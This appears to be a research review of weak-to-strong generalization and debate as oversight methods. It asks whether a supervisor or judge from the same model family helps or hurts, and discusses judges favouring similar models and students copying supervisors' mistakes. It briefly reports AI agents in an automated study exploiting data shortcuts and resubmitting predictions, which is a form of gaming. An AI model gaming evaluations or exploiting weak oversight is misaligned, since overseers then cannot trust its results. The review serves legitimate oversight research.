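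Goel and colleagues report that the correlation of −0.35 is significant at the 1% level. If their test treated the 180 runs as independent, it overstated the evidence, because runs on the same task have much the same similarity. With only 15 independent observations, one per task, a correlation would have to reach about −0.53 to be significant even at the 5% level.

Their measure of gain also differs from PGR, because it starts from the student's own accuracy instead of the supervisor's. On the average scores, the student achieved 66% of the improvement that correct labels would have brought (7.4 of 11.2 points), but its PGR was 46% (3.3 of 7.1 points). The two measures can even rank tasks in opposite orders, as in this invented example:

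| | Start | Supervisor | Trained student | Ceiling | Gain | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 60% | 80% | 82% | 90% | 22 points | 20% |
| Task B | 80% | 80% | 86% | 90% | 6 points | 60% |

A negative correlation between similarity and gain therefore doesn't imply one between similarity and PGR. Goel and colleagues chose their measure because they doubt that the usual ceiling is a true upper limit. They acknowledge that they haven't established causation. That would require making a model less similar to another without making it less capable, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

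### Related pairs in the same data

In three of the 12 pairs, one each for Gemma, Qwen and Llama, both models come from the same family. The paper's appendix doesn't list the gain for each pair, but it gives each student's accuracy on the four groups of items.

Phi-2 has no relative among the students, so including it would make a simple average over related and unrelated pairs misleading. Leaving it out gives a balanced set of nine pairs, in which each supervisor teaches one relative and two unrelated students. Differences in supervisor and student quality should then largely cancel out.

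| Student's accuracy where | Three related pairs | Six unrelated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Only the ceiling model was right | 72.6% | 72.8% |
| Only the supervisor was right | 41.3% | 40.7% |

The differences are well under one point. The choice of student matters far more. On items that only the supervisor got right, Gemma 2 9B averaged 46% with these three supervisors, while Qwen2.5-7B averaged only 36%. All three students followed Phi-2 more than any other supervisor, whether it was right or wrong.

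So when two models disagree, family seems to have little effect on which one the student follows. But family could affect how often they disagree. Related models may fail on the same items more often, which would leave fewer items for the supervisor to correct. The published averages don't show how many items each pair had in each group. There were also only three related pairs, and the confidence loss may have hidden a difference by making students copy less.

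### Which mistakes students copy

A supervisor's mistakes do less harm if the student doesn't learn them. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with their supervisors, most clearly on items the supervisors got wrong. They had expected larger students to be better at imitating their supervisors, since larger students have more capacity and the training rewards imitation.

This trend fits the idea that similarity increases copying, because a larger student is usually less like a given small supervisor. But a larger student is also better at the task, which could explain the trend equally well, and similarity and ability change together across one family's sizes. Larger students were still affected by their supervisors' mistakes. In reward modelling, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through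 the data.

Burns and colleagues therefore created artificial supervisors whose mistakes they could control. In one set of experiments, a mid-sized model turned science questions into lists of features, and the student was a linear classifier that used all of them. The experiments compared three kinds of label:

- **Mistakes the student can reproduce.** The supervisor was a classifier that used only some of the same features, so the student could imitate it exactly. The student improved very little on the supervisor, and agreed with it far more often than the supervisor was right.

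- **Random mistakes.** The researchers flipped correct labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the supervisor's. The student became much more accurate than its labels.

- **Both at once.** They added random mistakes to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 of the features. The student recovered roughly that supervisor's original accuracy.

In the last case, the student filtered out the random mistakes and kept the systematic ones. The first kind of supervisor is an extreme case of similarity, because the student has all of its features. This example supports the view that similarity lowers the gain, at least when the student can easily represent the supervisor's mistakes.

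Another experiment fine-tuned language models on several sets of labels for each dataset, all with the same number of mistakes. Depending on the set, the mistakes were random, on the longest or shortest questions, or on the questions where the ceiling model was least confident or most confidently correct. Results varied widely between sets. When the longest questions had the wrong labels, students learned these mistakes much faster than a real supervisor's mistakes, because length is easy to detect. With random mistakes, students often kept improving throughout training.

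In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues made imitation trivial by adding the supervisor's verdict to the end of every question before asking the student for its own answer. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary fine-tuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss. These drops are far larger than any difference between related and unrelated pairs in the data from Goel and colleagues. If a superhuman model could predict its human supervisors' verdicts almost as easily, being unrelated to them would do little to prevent imitation. The test probably exaggerates the danger, because a real model would have to work out the verdicts itself.

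### Why disagreement can measure the gain

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a result that helps explain these experiments. They call the student's remaining disagreement with its supervisor after training the misfit. Under their assumptions,

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

where error is the average squared distance from the correct answers, and misfit is the average squared distance between the trained student's answers and the supervisor's labels. The student must therefore improve on its supervisor by at least as much as it fails to imitate it.

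Suppose three chatbot answers all deserve 6 out of 10, but the supervisor scores them 5, 6 and 10. The student's features are the same for all three answers, so it has to give them the same score. The score closest to the labels is their average, 7.

- The supervisor's error is (1 + 0 + 16) / 3 = 5.67.

- The misfit is (4 + 1 + 9) / 3 = 4.67.

- The student's error is 1, which is exactly 5.67 − 4.67.

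The student has averaged out the variation in the labels. It still scores everything a point too high, because the supervisor's scores were a point too high on average.

Now suppose the supervisor only counted lines, and the answers were 5, 6 and 10 lines long. A student that can use length as a feature can match all three labels exactly. The misfit and the guaranteed improvement are then both zero, and the student's error is 5.67, the same as the supervisor's. Essentially the same thing happened when Burns and colleagues gave the supervisor a subset of the student's features.

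The proof is geometric. The student learns the set of answers closest to the labels, out of all the sets it could learn. The correct answers are also a set it could learn. The labels, the student's answers and the correct answers then form a triangle with an angle of at least 90 degrees at the student's answers, and a version of Pythagoras' theorem gives the bound.

This result assumes that the set of functions the student could learn is convex, meaning that a weighted average of any two is also in the set. That holds if training changes only a final linear layer, but generally not if it changes the whole network. The student must also be able to represent the correct answers and must find the best possible fit to the labels. Charikar and colleagues relax these last two requirements, which adds error terms that shrink as the student's features improve and the number of examples grows. The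 theorem concerns squared error, whereas most of the experiments above trained classifiers with a different loss.

It also doesn't directly explain the correlation that Goel and colleagues found. They measured similarity before training, while misfit is the difference that remains after training. A student that starts out very different from its supervisor may still learn all of the supervisor's mistakes, leaving no misfit and no guaranteed gain.

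The theorem covers one kind of shared error. If the supervisor makes a mistake that the student's features can reproduce, the student copies it, and the bound correctly gives no guarantee of improvement. If neither model has the features needed for the correct answer, the basic theorem doesn't apply, and the relaxed version has a larger error term. The theory doesn't model a student that has a mistaken belief before fine-tuning, because its student starts with only features and learns everything else from the labels. The theorem therefore can't show what happens when a supervisor confirms a mistake that the student would have made anyway.

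### When mistakes act like noise

*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) uses the example of recognizing a car's brand to explain why it might help for the student and supervisor to use different features. The student identifies the brand from the logo, which takes few features, while the supervisor uses the car's overall design, which takes many. If the supervisor was trained on a limited number of examples with noisy labels, it will have learned some chance patterns in car designs. Those patterns have almost nothing to do with logos, so the resulting mistakes act like random noise for the student.

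The student can average out random noise if it has enough examples. In this theory, the error caused by the noise is proportional to d/N, where d is roughly the number of features the student needs and N is the number of examples the supervisor has labelled. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 labels cuts this part of the error to about a tenth. If the student also relied on design, it would learn some of the supervisor's chance patterns, because they would fit its own features.

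The paper proves an exact result only for features with a Gaussian distribution. Its analysis also assumes that both models have negligible bias, as Moniri and Hassani (2025) point out in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Bias here means error that would remain even with unlimited training examples. This is the kind of error most relevant to one model family, because a misconception that both models absorbed from the same text is likely to be bias. The theory therefore can't show that dissimilarity would remove such a misconception, or how much harm it does when the models share it.

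Moniri and Hassani also show that a student can outperform its supervisor even if their features are identical. In one of their settings, both are linear models trained with a penalty on large weights, which discourages a model from fitting chance patterns. There, a student with a suitable penalty can outperform a supervisor whose penalty was too small, but not one whose penalty was ideal or too large. Different features are therefore only one of several possible sources of gain.

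In another of their settings, a task has an easy part that is specific to it and a hard part that many tasks share. The supervisor learns only the easy part. The student learns that part from the supervisor's labels and already knows the hard part from its own pre-training. This setting is closer to the argument for similarity, because the supervisor has to convey what the task is but doesn't have to be able to do all of it.

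The work of Yao and colleagues on pre-training does allow for systematic mistakes in the labels. Let r be the distance between the student's current parameters and the correct ones. They prove that, once the student is close enough to the correct parameters, training pulls it towards them with a strength of at least

μr² − φr

where μ depends on the task and φ is a limit on how far the supervisor's bias distorts training. This is positive only while r is greater than φ/μ. Within that distance, the student may stop improving, and twice as much bias makes the distance twice as large. The inequality contains the size of the supervisor's bias, but no term for whether the student began with the same bias.

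### The missing comparison

The obvious experiment is to give the same student two equally accurate supervisors, one from its own family and one from another. A brief search found no such experiment, though one may exist.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* comes fairly close to testing this. It paired supervisors and students within families and also across them, with Llama3.2-3B supervising Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B supervising Llama3-8B. Students scored roughly 1.0 to 1.5 points lower on average when their supervisor came from the other family. Each supervisor taught one related and one unrelated student, so a difference in quality between the supervisors is less likely to explain the gap. This is weak evidence that similarity helps, but the supervisors wrote whole answers, and students may learn more easily from answers in a familiar style. That advantage would largely disappear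 if the supervisors gave only yes-or-no labels.

EleutherAI's experiment with a Qwen supervisor and a Llama student can't settle the question, because it had no related supervisor for comparison.

A matched experiment would be fairly cheap to run on open models. For each task, researchers could fine-tune a Qwen supervisor and a Llama supervisor to equal accuracy, then have each label the same examples for a Qwen student and a Llama student. They should equalize accuracy by giving the better supervisor fewer training examples. Randomly flipping some of the better supervisor's labels would also work, but students easily ignore random mistakes, so the comparison would favour that supervisor. For a given student and task, the starting score and the ceiling would be the same under both supervisors, so gain and PGR would rank the supervisors in the same order.

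## Does a judge from the debaters' own family judge differently?

Similarity between the weak and strong models could also matter in debate, where the weak model is the judge. It might more readily accept arguments that resemble its own writing and reasoning, or it might share the debaters' errors and so accept a wrong answer that a judge from another family would question.

The main debate studies don't isolate either effect, because they don't compare related and unrelated judges of equal ability. The best evidence of favouritism comes from a simpler experiment in which models mark one another's answers.

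### A gap in ability or a hidden text

Some debate experiments put the judge at a disadvantage by hiding a text that the debaters can read, and others by using a less capable model as the judge, such as a smaller one from the same family. When the text is hidden, the judge sees only the question, the possible answers and the passages the debaters quote, and a program checks that the quotes are genuine. In this setup, the judge can be the same model as the debaters, because its only disadvantage is that it hasn't read the full text.

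Hiding the text from the judge mainly tests whether debaters can find the right evidence. Kenton and colleagues point out that in Khan and colleagues' earlier study, verified quotes alone helped the judge more than quotes and arguments together. A person supervising a superhuman system might have every relevant document and still be unable to follow the reasoning, which is closer to a gap in ability than a gap in information.

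The choice of questions probably also affects how much a shared model family matters, though this is an inference. The judge and debaters have few prior beliefs to share about an invented story, but on questions of logic or medicine the judge can fall back on what it learned in training, including any misconceptions it shares with the debaters. Experiments with hidden texts may therefore understate the effect of family.

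Both kinds of experiment usually compare debate with consultancy, where only one model argues. In assigned consultancy, the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, so a judge that always believes it scores 50%. In open consultancy, the consultant defends the answer it would have given anyway. In the study by Kenton and colleagues, that answer was right 84% of the time on the tasks with no hidden text, so a judge that always believed the consultant would score 84%. A high score in open consultancy is therefore little evidence of good oversight, which depends on how the judge does on the other 16%, where the consultant is wrong.

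A third baseline is the judge answering with no help. Debate has to beat this one to be worth its cost.

### Four judges for Gemini 1.5 Pro

Kenton and colleagues ran their debates in 2024, with models that are now several generations old. Two copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for opposite answers over three rounds, on 128 questions from each of nine tasks. Debate beat assigned consultancy throughout. When the text was hidden, it also beat the judge working alone, except with the weakest judge. These are the results for the five text tasks where nothing was hidden:

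| Judge | Relation to the debaters | Debate compared with the judge alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Same developer, different model line | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Different developer | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Same developer, earlier generation | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Same model | Worse |

Debate clearly helped only GPT-3.5, the one judge from another developer, but this is weak evidence that family matters because the judges also differed in ability. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to make use of the arguments, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. The fairest comparison is between GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which were about equally good judges. Their p-values fall on either side of the usual 5% threshold, but this can easily happen when two effects are nearly the same size. Kenton and colleagues don't test whether the two effects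 differ or separate the influence of family from that of ability.

They also tested whether better debaters lead to more accurate verdicts. Five debaters argued against one another in single-round debates: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that picked the most persuasive of four drafts. Each received an Elo rating, a chess measure that rises with wins, especially over strong opponents. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, more persuasive debaters led to slightly more accurate verdicts when the text was hidden. On the other tasks, the debaters' persuasiveness and the judge's accuracy both varied little.

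In this tournament, both Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest. Kenton and colleagues speculate that a judge may prefer text from its own model family, but they didn't test this. They could have checked by running the same tournament with GPT-3.5 as the judge. If they are right, the debaters' ratings, which come from the judge's verdicts, would partly measure how closely each debater resembles the judge.

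### Thirteen models in both roles

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) used a much wider range of models in its debate game, with 13 models from five developers serving as both judges and debaters. The debaters argued for three rounds per question, on 20 questions from each of four datasets. The judge won if it picked the correct answer, and the debaters won if it picked the wrong one.

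Each model has separate Elo ratings for judging and for debating. The ratings predict the judge's chance of success:

P(judge is right) = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − J)/400))

where D is the debaters' rating and J is the judge's. Equal ratings give 50%, and a judge 100 points ahead should be right 64% of the time. Engels and colleagues plot these ratings against a third one, from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They use it as a rough measure of general ability.

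On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods, judging ratings rose with general ability while debating ratings stayed flat. Stronger debaters were therefore no better at misleading a given judge. This dataset has no text to hide, so the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Results were similar on two of the other datasets, and on the fourth, BoolQ, both ratings were mostly flat.

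Engels and colleagues then estimated how often oversight would succeed when the strongest debater is 400 Arena points above the first judge, a gap at which people would prefer the weaker model only about one time in eleven. The estimate allows for bootstrapping through intermediate models, where every step has to succeed. For debate, the estimated success rate was 51.7%, and as the gap grows it levels off at about 50%, which is what a judge would score by guessing.

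That number is an extrapolation. The 13 models span only 274 Arena points, so no pair was 400 points apart, and the estimate depends on the fitted lines continuing beyond the data. It still suggests that debate alone would add almost nothing with a gap of that size.

Sharing a family with the debaters could be distorting the judges' ratings. Google and Meta each supplied five of the models, so 40 of the 169 combinations of judge and debater pair two different models from one developer, and another 13 pair a model with itself. Engels and colleagues don't analyse these separately, but they could, because the Elo formula gives each model one judging rating whoever is debating. If judges did worse with debaters from their own family than the ratings predict, those pairs would fall below the curve. With 20 questions per dataset, the result for any one pair is noisy, but an average over 40 pairs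 might be informative.

### A critic that is free to agree

In the more recent experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the same strong model played both proposer and critic, and the critic was free to agree with the proposer. A weaker judge then decided whether the proposed solution was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 grid puzzles, and nothing was hidden from the judge. The baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

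The score is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct solutions and recognizing incorrect ones. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is 70% accurate, but its F1 is 0.82 on the correct solutions and 0 on the incorrect ones, which averages to a macro-F1 of 0.41.

The last two columns below come from a review of transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict. They show how often the judge worked through the problem itself instead of only summarizing what the debaters wrote.

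| Debater and judge | Gain from debate, in points of macro-F1 | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped the first three pairs a lot, although a simpler prompt for the judge cut the gain for the first pair to 7.3 points. The last two gains are too small to distinguish from zero. In the pairs that benefited, the judge approved fewer wrong solutions. This matters for training because approving a wrong solution rewards the model for a mistake.

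Elasky and colleagues explain the split by two conditions. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims. Both conditions held for the first three pairs and failed for the last two. With gpt-oss, the critic was slightly worse than the unaided judge, and with the weaker Qwen pair it was only 0.7 points better. The gap in problem-solving ability explains the split less well, since it was wider for the weaker Qwen pair, which gained nothing, than for the stronger one.

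Every judge in this study comes from the same developer as its debaters, so the study can't show how a judge from another developer would have decided. Elasky and colleagues don't discuss model family as a factor. They do acknowledge that five pairs are too few to separate the effect of the critic's advantage over the judge from the effect of broader differences in capability.

The results suggest that closeness within a family doesn't determine whether debate works. In two of the pairs, the judge and debaters are different sizes from the same generation, and debate helped only one of those pairs. Related judges also aren't always lenient. When they saw only the solution, the Qwen and Gemini judges in the pairs that debate helped approved too many wrong solutions, while Opus 4.5 rejected too many correct ones from its successor.

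### When models mark one another's answers

Goel and colleagues measured favouritism more directly, without a debate. Nine judges marked free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam benchmark. Each judge marked the answers right or wrong without an answer key, and a model's score is the share of its answers that the judge accepted. The models also answered the same questions as multiple choice, and Goel and colleagues used those answers to calculate each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. They measured similarity with CAPA, which is agreement beyond what accuracy alone would produce.

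Models' scores correlated strongly with their similarity to the judge, at 0.84 on average. Accuracy explains much of this, because accurate models deserve high scores and also tend to be more like a capable judge. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained statistically significant for all nine. The last column below shows how much higher a model's score is, at equal accuracy, when its CAPA similarity to the judge is 0.1 higher.

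| Judge | Correlation after controlling for accuracy | Extra score per 0.1 of similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 | 5.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.43 | 4.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.42 | 4.7 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 11.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.45 | 6.1 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.35 | 4.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.65 | 7.6 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.65 | 7.1 points |
| Ministral 8B | 0.60 | 8.2 points |

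Similarity mattered more for the smaller judges, which is a concern for experiments on oversight, where the judge is the small model by design.

In the most striking example, Qwen2.5-72B as judge accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B but 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, at 51% against 41%.

This example probably exaggerates the bias. According to the paper's appendix, most models did worse in free text than on multiple choice, but the chat versions of Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 did particularly well in free text. The 7B model's answers may therefore have been better than its 41% suggests. The fitted equation for this judge also suggests that the example exaggerates the bias. Ten points of accuracy add about 10.4 points to the score, so similarity alone could put the less accurate model 4 points ahead only if its CAPA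 were about 0.30 higher, which is a large difference. The correlations also control for multiple-choice accuracy, so the same problem could affect them. Goel and colleagues also had five models mark the free-text answers with access to the correct options. Those marks are a better measure, so repeating the analysis with them would be a useful check.

The word "favour" may also suggest the wrong cause. A judge with no answer key can produce this pattern without preferring anyone's style. Suppose it accepts every answer that matches its own, and two models, one of them its relative, are each right on 50 of 100 questions. The judge agrees with each model on 45 of its right answers. It also shares 20 mistakes with its relative but only 8 with the unrelated model, so the relative scores 65 and the other model 53. The gap comes entirely from shared errors. CAPA measures shared errors, so this explanation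 seems at least as likely as a preference for familiar writing, but the experiment can't distinguish them, and the difference matters a good deal in a debate.

### What cancels in a debate

No experiment has tested the argument here directly. Suppose two copies of one model argue for answers A and B, and the judge adds up what it has seen:

lean towards A = (a + f) − (b + f) + p = a − b + p

Here a and b are the strengths of the two arguments, f is the judge's favour towards the model making them, and p is how far the judge already leaned towards A. The favour cancels because both debaters receive it, but p remains. If A is correct and its argument is stronger by 3 to 2, a judge with no prior lean picks A however large f is. A judge that already leaned towards B by 2 because of a misconception picks B.

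In consultancy, the judge hears only a + f + p and must decide whether that is enough. A judge that favours the consultant accepts more of its answers, including wrong ones. Part of debate's advantage over consultancy in a one-family experiment could therefore come from removing this bias, which an unrelated judge would have less of to begin with.

An experiment with unrelated models supports the first part of this reasoning. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained copies of Meta's Llama-3-8B to argue about stories that the judge, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, could not read. Before any adjustment, the judge sided with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned the judge to reduce this and then compared four formats:

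| Format | What the judge sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | An argument for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | An argument for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both arguments together, each written without sight of the other | 75% |
| Debate | Both arguments together, with replies | 77% |

The rise from 68% to 72% comes from cancelling the judge's general tendency to believe the speaker. Suppose the judge gives a consultant arguing for A an 80% chance of being right and a consultant arguing for B a 65% chance. Judged separately, both are accepted, so one of the two verdicts is wrong. Averaging the verdicts cancels the tendency and gives A a (80 + 35)/2 = 57.5% chance. This tendency has nothing to do with family, but averaging would also cancel any favour towards a consultant from the judge's own family.

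The cancellation fails when the debaters come from different families, as in the Elo tournament where the Gemini judges marked down GPT-3.5. It may also fail if a model argues less convincingly for answers it believes are false, a possibility Kenton and colleagues raise because developers train their models to be honest. This would usually favor the correct answer, but when the debaters believe something false, the copy defending the correct answer has to argue against its own beliefs.

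The format used by Elasky and colleagues weakens the cancellation further because the critic may agree with the proposer, leaving the judge with two copies of one model supporting the same answer and none opposing it. The critics approved wrong solutions more often than they invented objections to correct ones. In the three pairs that benefited, judges ended up within 3 points of the critic's own macro-F1, so they evidently adopted much of the critic's judgment, and probably some of its blind spots. Assigning one copy to oppose the solution would guarantee an objection, though perhaps a weak one.

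More rounds of argument are unlikely to correct a shared false belief. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three, Arnesen and colleagues found that verdicts were equally accurate without replies, and Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals. Judges seem to gain from seeing a case for each side, or a single critique, but very little from the exchange that follows.

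There is a little evidence on how often shared beliefs cause a judge's mistakes. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro misjudged while judging copies of itself, the closest relationship possible. Twelve were logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw. The other 12 came from TruthfulQA, where shared misconceptions should be most common. Six of these had ambiguous questions, and the mistakes in the rest had various causes, such as weak arguments for the right answer and an inattentive judge. None of the categories is a false belief shared by judge and debaters, but a person classifying transcripts could easily miss such a belief, because a judge that accepts a familiar falsehood may just look inattentive.

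### Judging from outputs alone

These four debate studies draw their conclusions from what the models wrote and which answer the judge chose. They don't use the debaters' activations to check what the debaters represent as true. Other debate studies may have done so.

They do have substitutes based on outputs. Kenton and colleagues treat the answer a debater gives when asked directly, outside the debate, as the one it prefers. Elasky and colleagues record whether the critic agrees before anyone has argued. Both methods show what a model says it thinks, which is enough for many purposes. But a model can give a wrong answer while its activations contain the right one, as the probe experiments on weak-to-strong students showed.

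Access to the models' internals would help separate the two explanations for a wrong verdict. A researcher could train one probe on the debaters and another on the judge, using questions with known answers, and then use the probes to sort the failed debates. If both probes point to the false answer, a shared belief is the likely cause. If both point to the correct answer, the judge probably had the information but the debate persuaded it otherwise. The usual caution about probes applies.

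Several of the models in these studies have public weights, including the Qwen3.5 and gpt-oss pairs, so an outside group could probe both judge and debaters. Outsiders can't do this for the Gemini or Opus pairs. Arnesen and colleagues had the weights of their Llama debaters but could reach their GPT-4-Turbo judge only through OpenAI's interface, so they could have probed only the debaters.

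## Do results from one ladder hold for larger models, other families and human supervisors?

Small related pairs are cheap to train, so there will always be more results from them than from anything that resembles a person supervising a superhuman model. How far those results carry over depends on what someone wants to claim. Take the confidence loss, which gives a student partial credit for keeping its own answers. It raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% at the widest gap in the GPT-4 family, and people could cite that number for at least three different claims:

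- The method works: students trained this way outperform their supervisors. One clear success in a new setting is enough to show that this is possible there.

- The method beats an alternative, such as ordinary fine-tuning. Showing this takes both methods on the same models and tasks, at several sizes, because the ranking may change with size.

- People who used the method would recover about 80% of a superhuman model's ability. Showing this takes human labels, or evidence that a model's labels have much the same effect. It also takes some way to find out what the model could do with correct labels.

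### The same loss on a shorter ladder

EleutherAI compared the confidence loss with ordinary fine-tuning when Qwen1.5-0.5B supervised Llama 3 8B. The confidence loss did better on 16 of the 21 datasets that had a gap to recover, but the overall improvement was not statistically significant. A one-sided paired t-test gave p = 0.135, and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test gave p = 0.079.

If the loss had no effect, it would win on at least 16 of 21 datasets only about 1.3% of the time, which is stronger evidence than those p-values suggest. The published tests are less favourable because they also account for the size of each change. The Wilcoxon result implies that the changes on the five datasets where the loss did worse were among the larger ones. So the loss probably helps a little on most datasets and does more harm on a few, which is a problem for anyone who can't check which kind they have.

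EleutherAI attributes the small effect to scale. It estimated where its pair would fall in the GPT-4 series, assuming that GPT-4 has about two trillion parameters and that compute grows with the square of the parameter count. If so, the student used about 1/60,000 of GPT-4's compute and about 250 times its supervisor's. The loss also made little difference in that range of the original results, so the two studies may not disagree.

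A short ladder can miss an effect like this because its students copy few of their supervisor's mistakes, which leaves the loss little to correct. Burns and colleagues found that test accuracy typically rose throughout training when supervisor and student were close in size, but often rose and then fell when the gap was wide, as the student learned its supervisor's mistakes. The loss reduces this copying. At wide gaps, stopping training at the best point, rather than at the point chosen using the weak labels, raised PGR by about 5 percentage points with the loss and about 15 without it.

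EleutherAI also stopped training early, when the student best matched a separate set of weak labels. This probably improved the ordinary students and left less room for the loss to improve results.

The estimate of scale is rough, however, because it assumes that developers increase training text in proportion to parameters. They now give small models far more text than that. Meta trained its 1B Llama on up to nine trillion tokens, and at the same ratio a two-trillion-parameter model would need 18 quadrillion. The 8B student may therefore belong much higher in the GPT-4 range, where the loss should have helped more. Scale would then be only part of the explanation, and the early stopping or the choice of models would have to explain the rest.

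Testing the loss on a whole open family would help, but open families cover a narrow range of training compute. All Pythia models were trained on the same text, so the 12B model used only about 170 times as much compute as the 70M one. This is a little over two orders of magnitude, compared with seven in the GPT-4 series.

Other rankings change with model size too. Burns and colleagues also put five examples with the weak supervisor's labels in the student's prompt, without fine-tuning. This was much worse than ordinary fine-tuning for small students but as good or better for the largest ones, though fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally still won. A researcher with only small models would reasonably have dropped prompting early.

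Whether a method helps can also depend on the supervisor's accuracy. Training only on the supervisor's most confident labels helped when about 60% of its labels were correct, but not when 70% to 80% were. A claim that one method beats another therefore needs to state the model sizes and supervisor accuracies at which it holds, and testing a single pair of models can't establish that range.

### Moving a method to new tasks and a bigger model

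Anthropic's automated study gives some idea of how well methods transfer, because Wen and colleagues tried several of them elsewhere after the AI agents had finished. The agents had developed the methods on chat preferences, with a 0.5B Qwen model supervising a 4B one. The researchers applied two of the methods to judging whether solutions to maths and programming problems were correct. They let themselves adjust a method's settings, but not add or remove parts.

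Anthropic reports that the best method worked on both tasks, with a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code. The code score was still about double that of the best human-tuned baseline. The other method reached 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code. Wen and colleagues attribute the worse code results to the method's heavy reliance on the student's predictions before training, which were much weaker on code than on maths.

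This is decent evidence that the best method works on more than one task. But its PGR fell by half from maths to code, even with the same models and method, so nobody should assume the figure will carry over to human supervision.

Developing methods on chat preferences makes their transfer more credible. Agents that worked directly on maths or code found shortcuts in the data. One agent, for example, grouped programs by the model that had probably written them and worked out which groups were usually correct. Such shortcuts also worked on harder test problems of the same kind, so an ordinary test on unfamiliar questions wouldn't have exposed them. A method developed on chat couldn't have been fitted to those patterns.

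Weak supervision can fail on unfamiliar data even when the models and task stay the same. Jeon and colleagues found that ordinary weak-to-strong training often left students performing worse than their supervisors when the data differed from the supervisors' training data. Human supervisors would commonly be in this position, since they would have to judge kinds of work they had never seen.

Both transfers to maths and code kept the two Qwen models. For a test on a much larger model, Wen and colleagues moved posterior label estimation to Claude Sonnet 4, using chat preferences and Anthropic's production training system. This method had a PGR of 0.78 with the Qwen pair. On Sonnet 4, the best configuration gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. (Anthropic's announcement calls the method tested on Sonnet 4 the most effective one, but the technical post names this one, which wasn't.)

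The explanation that Wen and colleagues give is easiest to follow with some invented numbers. The method combines the supervisor's label with the untrained student's own leaning, and gives more weight to whichever seems more reliable. Suppose the supervisor is right 70% of the time and prefers answer A:

- If the student gives A only a 10% chance, the combined probability for A is (0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9), or about 21%. The method changes the label to B.

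- If the student gives A a 45% chance, the same calculation gives about 66%. The method keeps the supervisor's label.

On the production data, Sonnet's base model gave the two answers nearly equal probabilities, so the method had little basis for correcting labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they failed to bring out the model's knowledge. They asked it to choose A or B in a single token and did not try letting it reason first or comparing the probabilities of the full answers.

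This explanation is plausible, and it resembles the failure on code, where a method also depended on what the student could do before training. But the Sonnet result is almost no evidence about whether it matters that the supervisor and student come from the same family. The test differed from the Qwen experiment in developer, student size, preference data and training system. The original scores may also have been too high, since the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked. A weak signal from the student would hurt this method with any supervisor. To find out whether sharing a family mattered, researchers would have to keep Sonnet 4, its data and the method, and change only the supervisor's family.

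### Supervisors from unrelated lineages

The clearest success with an unrelated supervisor is the image experiment in which AlexNet supervised two DINO networks. Burns and colleagues had AlexNet label 40,000 photographs and used those labels to train only a linear classifier on top of each frozen DINO network. They then tested on another 10,000 photographs. AlexNet itself scored 56.6%.

| DINO network | Student | Strong ceiling | Student's lead over AlexNet | PGR |
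|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 63.7% | 4.1 points | 58% |
| ViT-B/8 | 64.2% | 74.9% | 7.6 points | 42% |

ViT-B/8 gained more accuracy from AlexNet's labels than the other student did, but it recovered a smaller share of its performance gap because that gap was more than twice as wide. Ranking the two students by PGR alone would therefore put the less accurate one first.

The experiment didn't include a related supervisor, so it can't show whether one would have done better or worse. Training a single layer to sort photographs is also very different from teaching a language model to judge answers.

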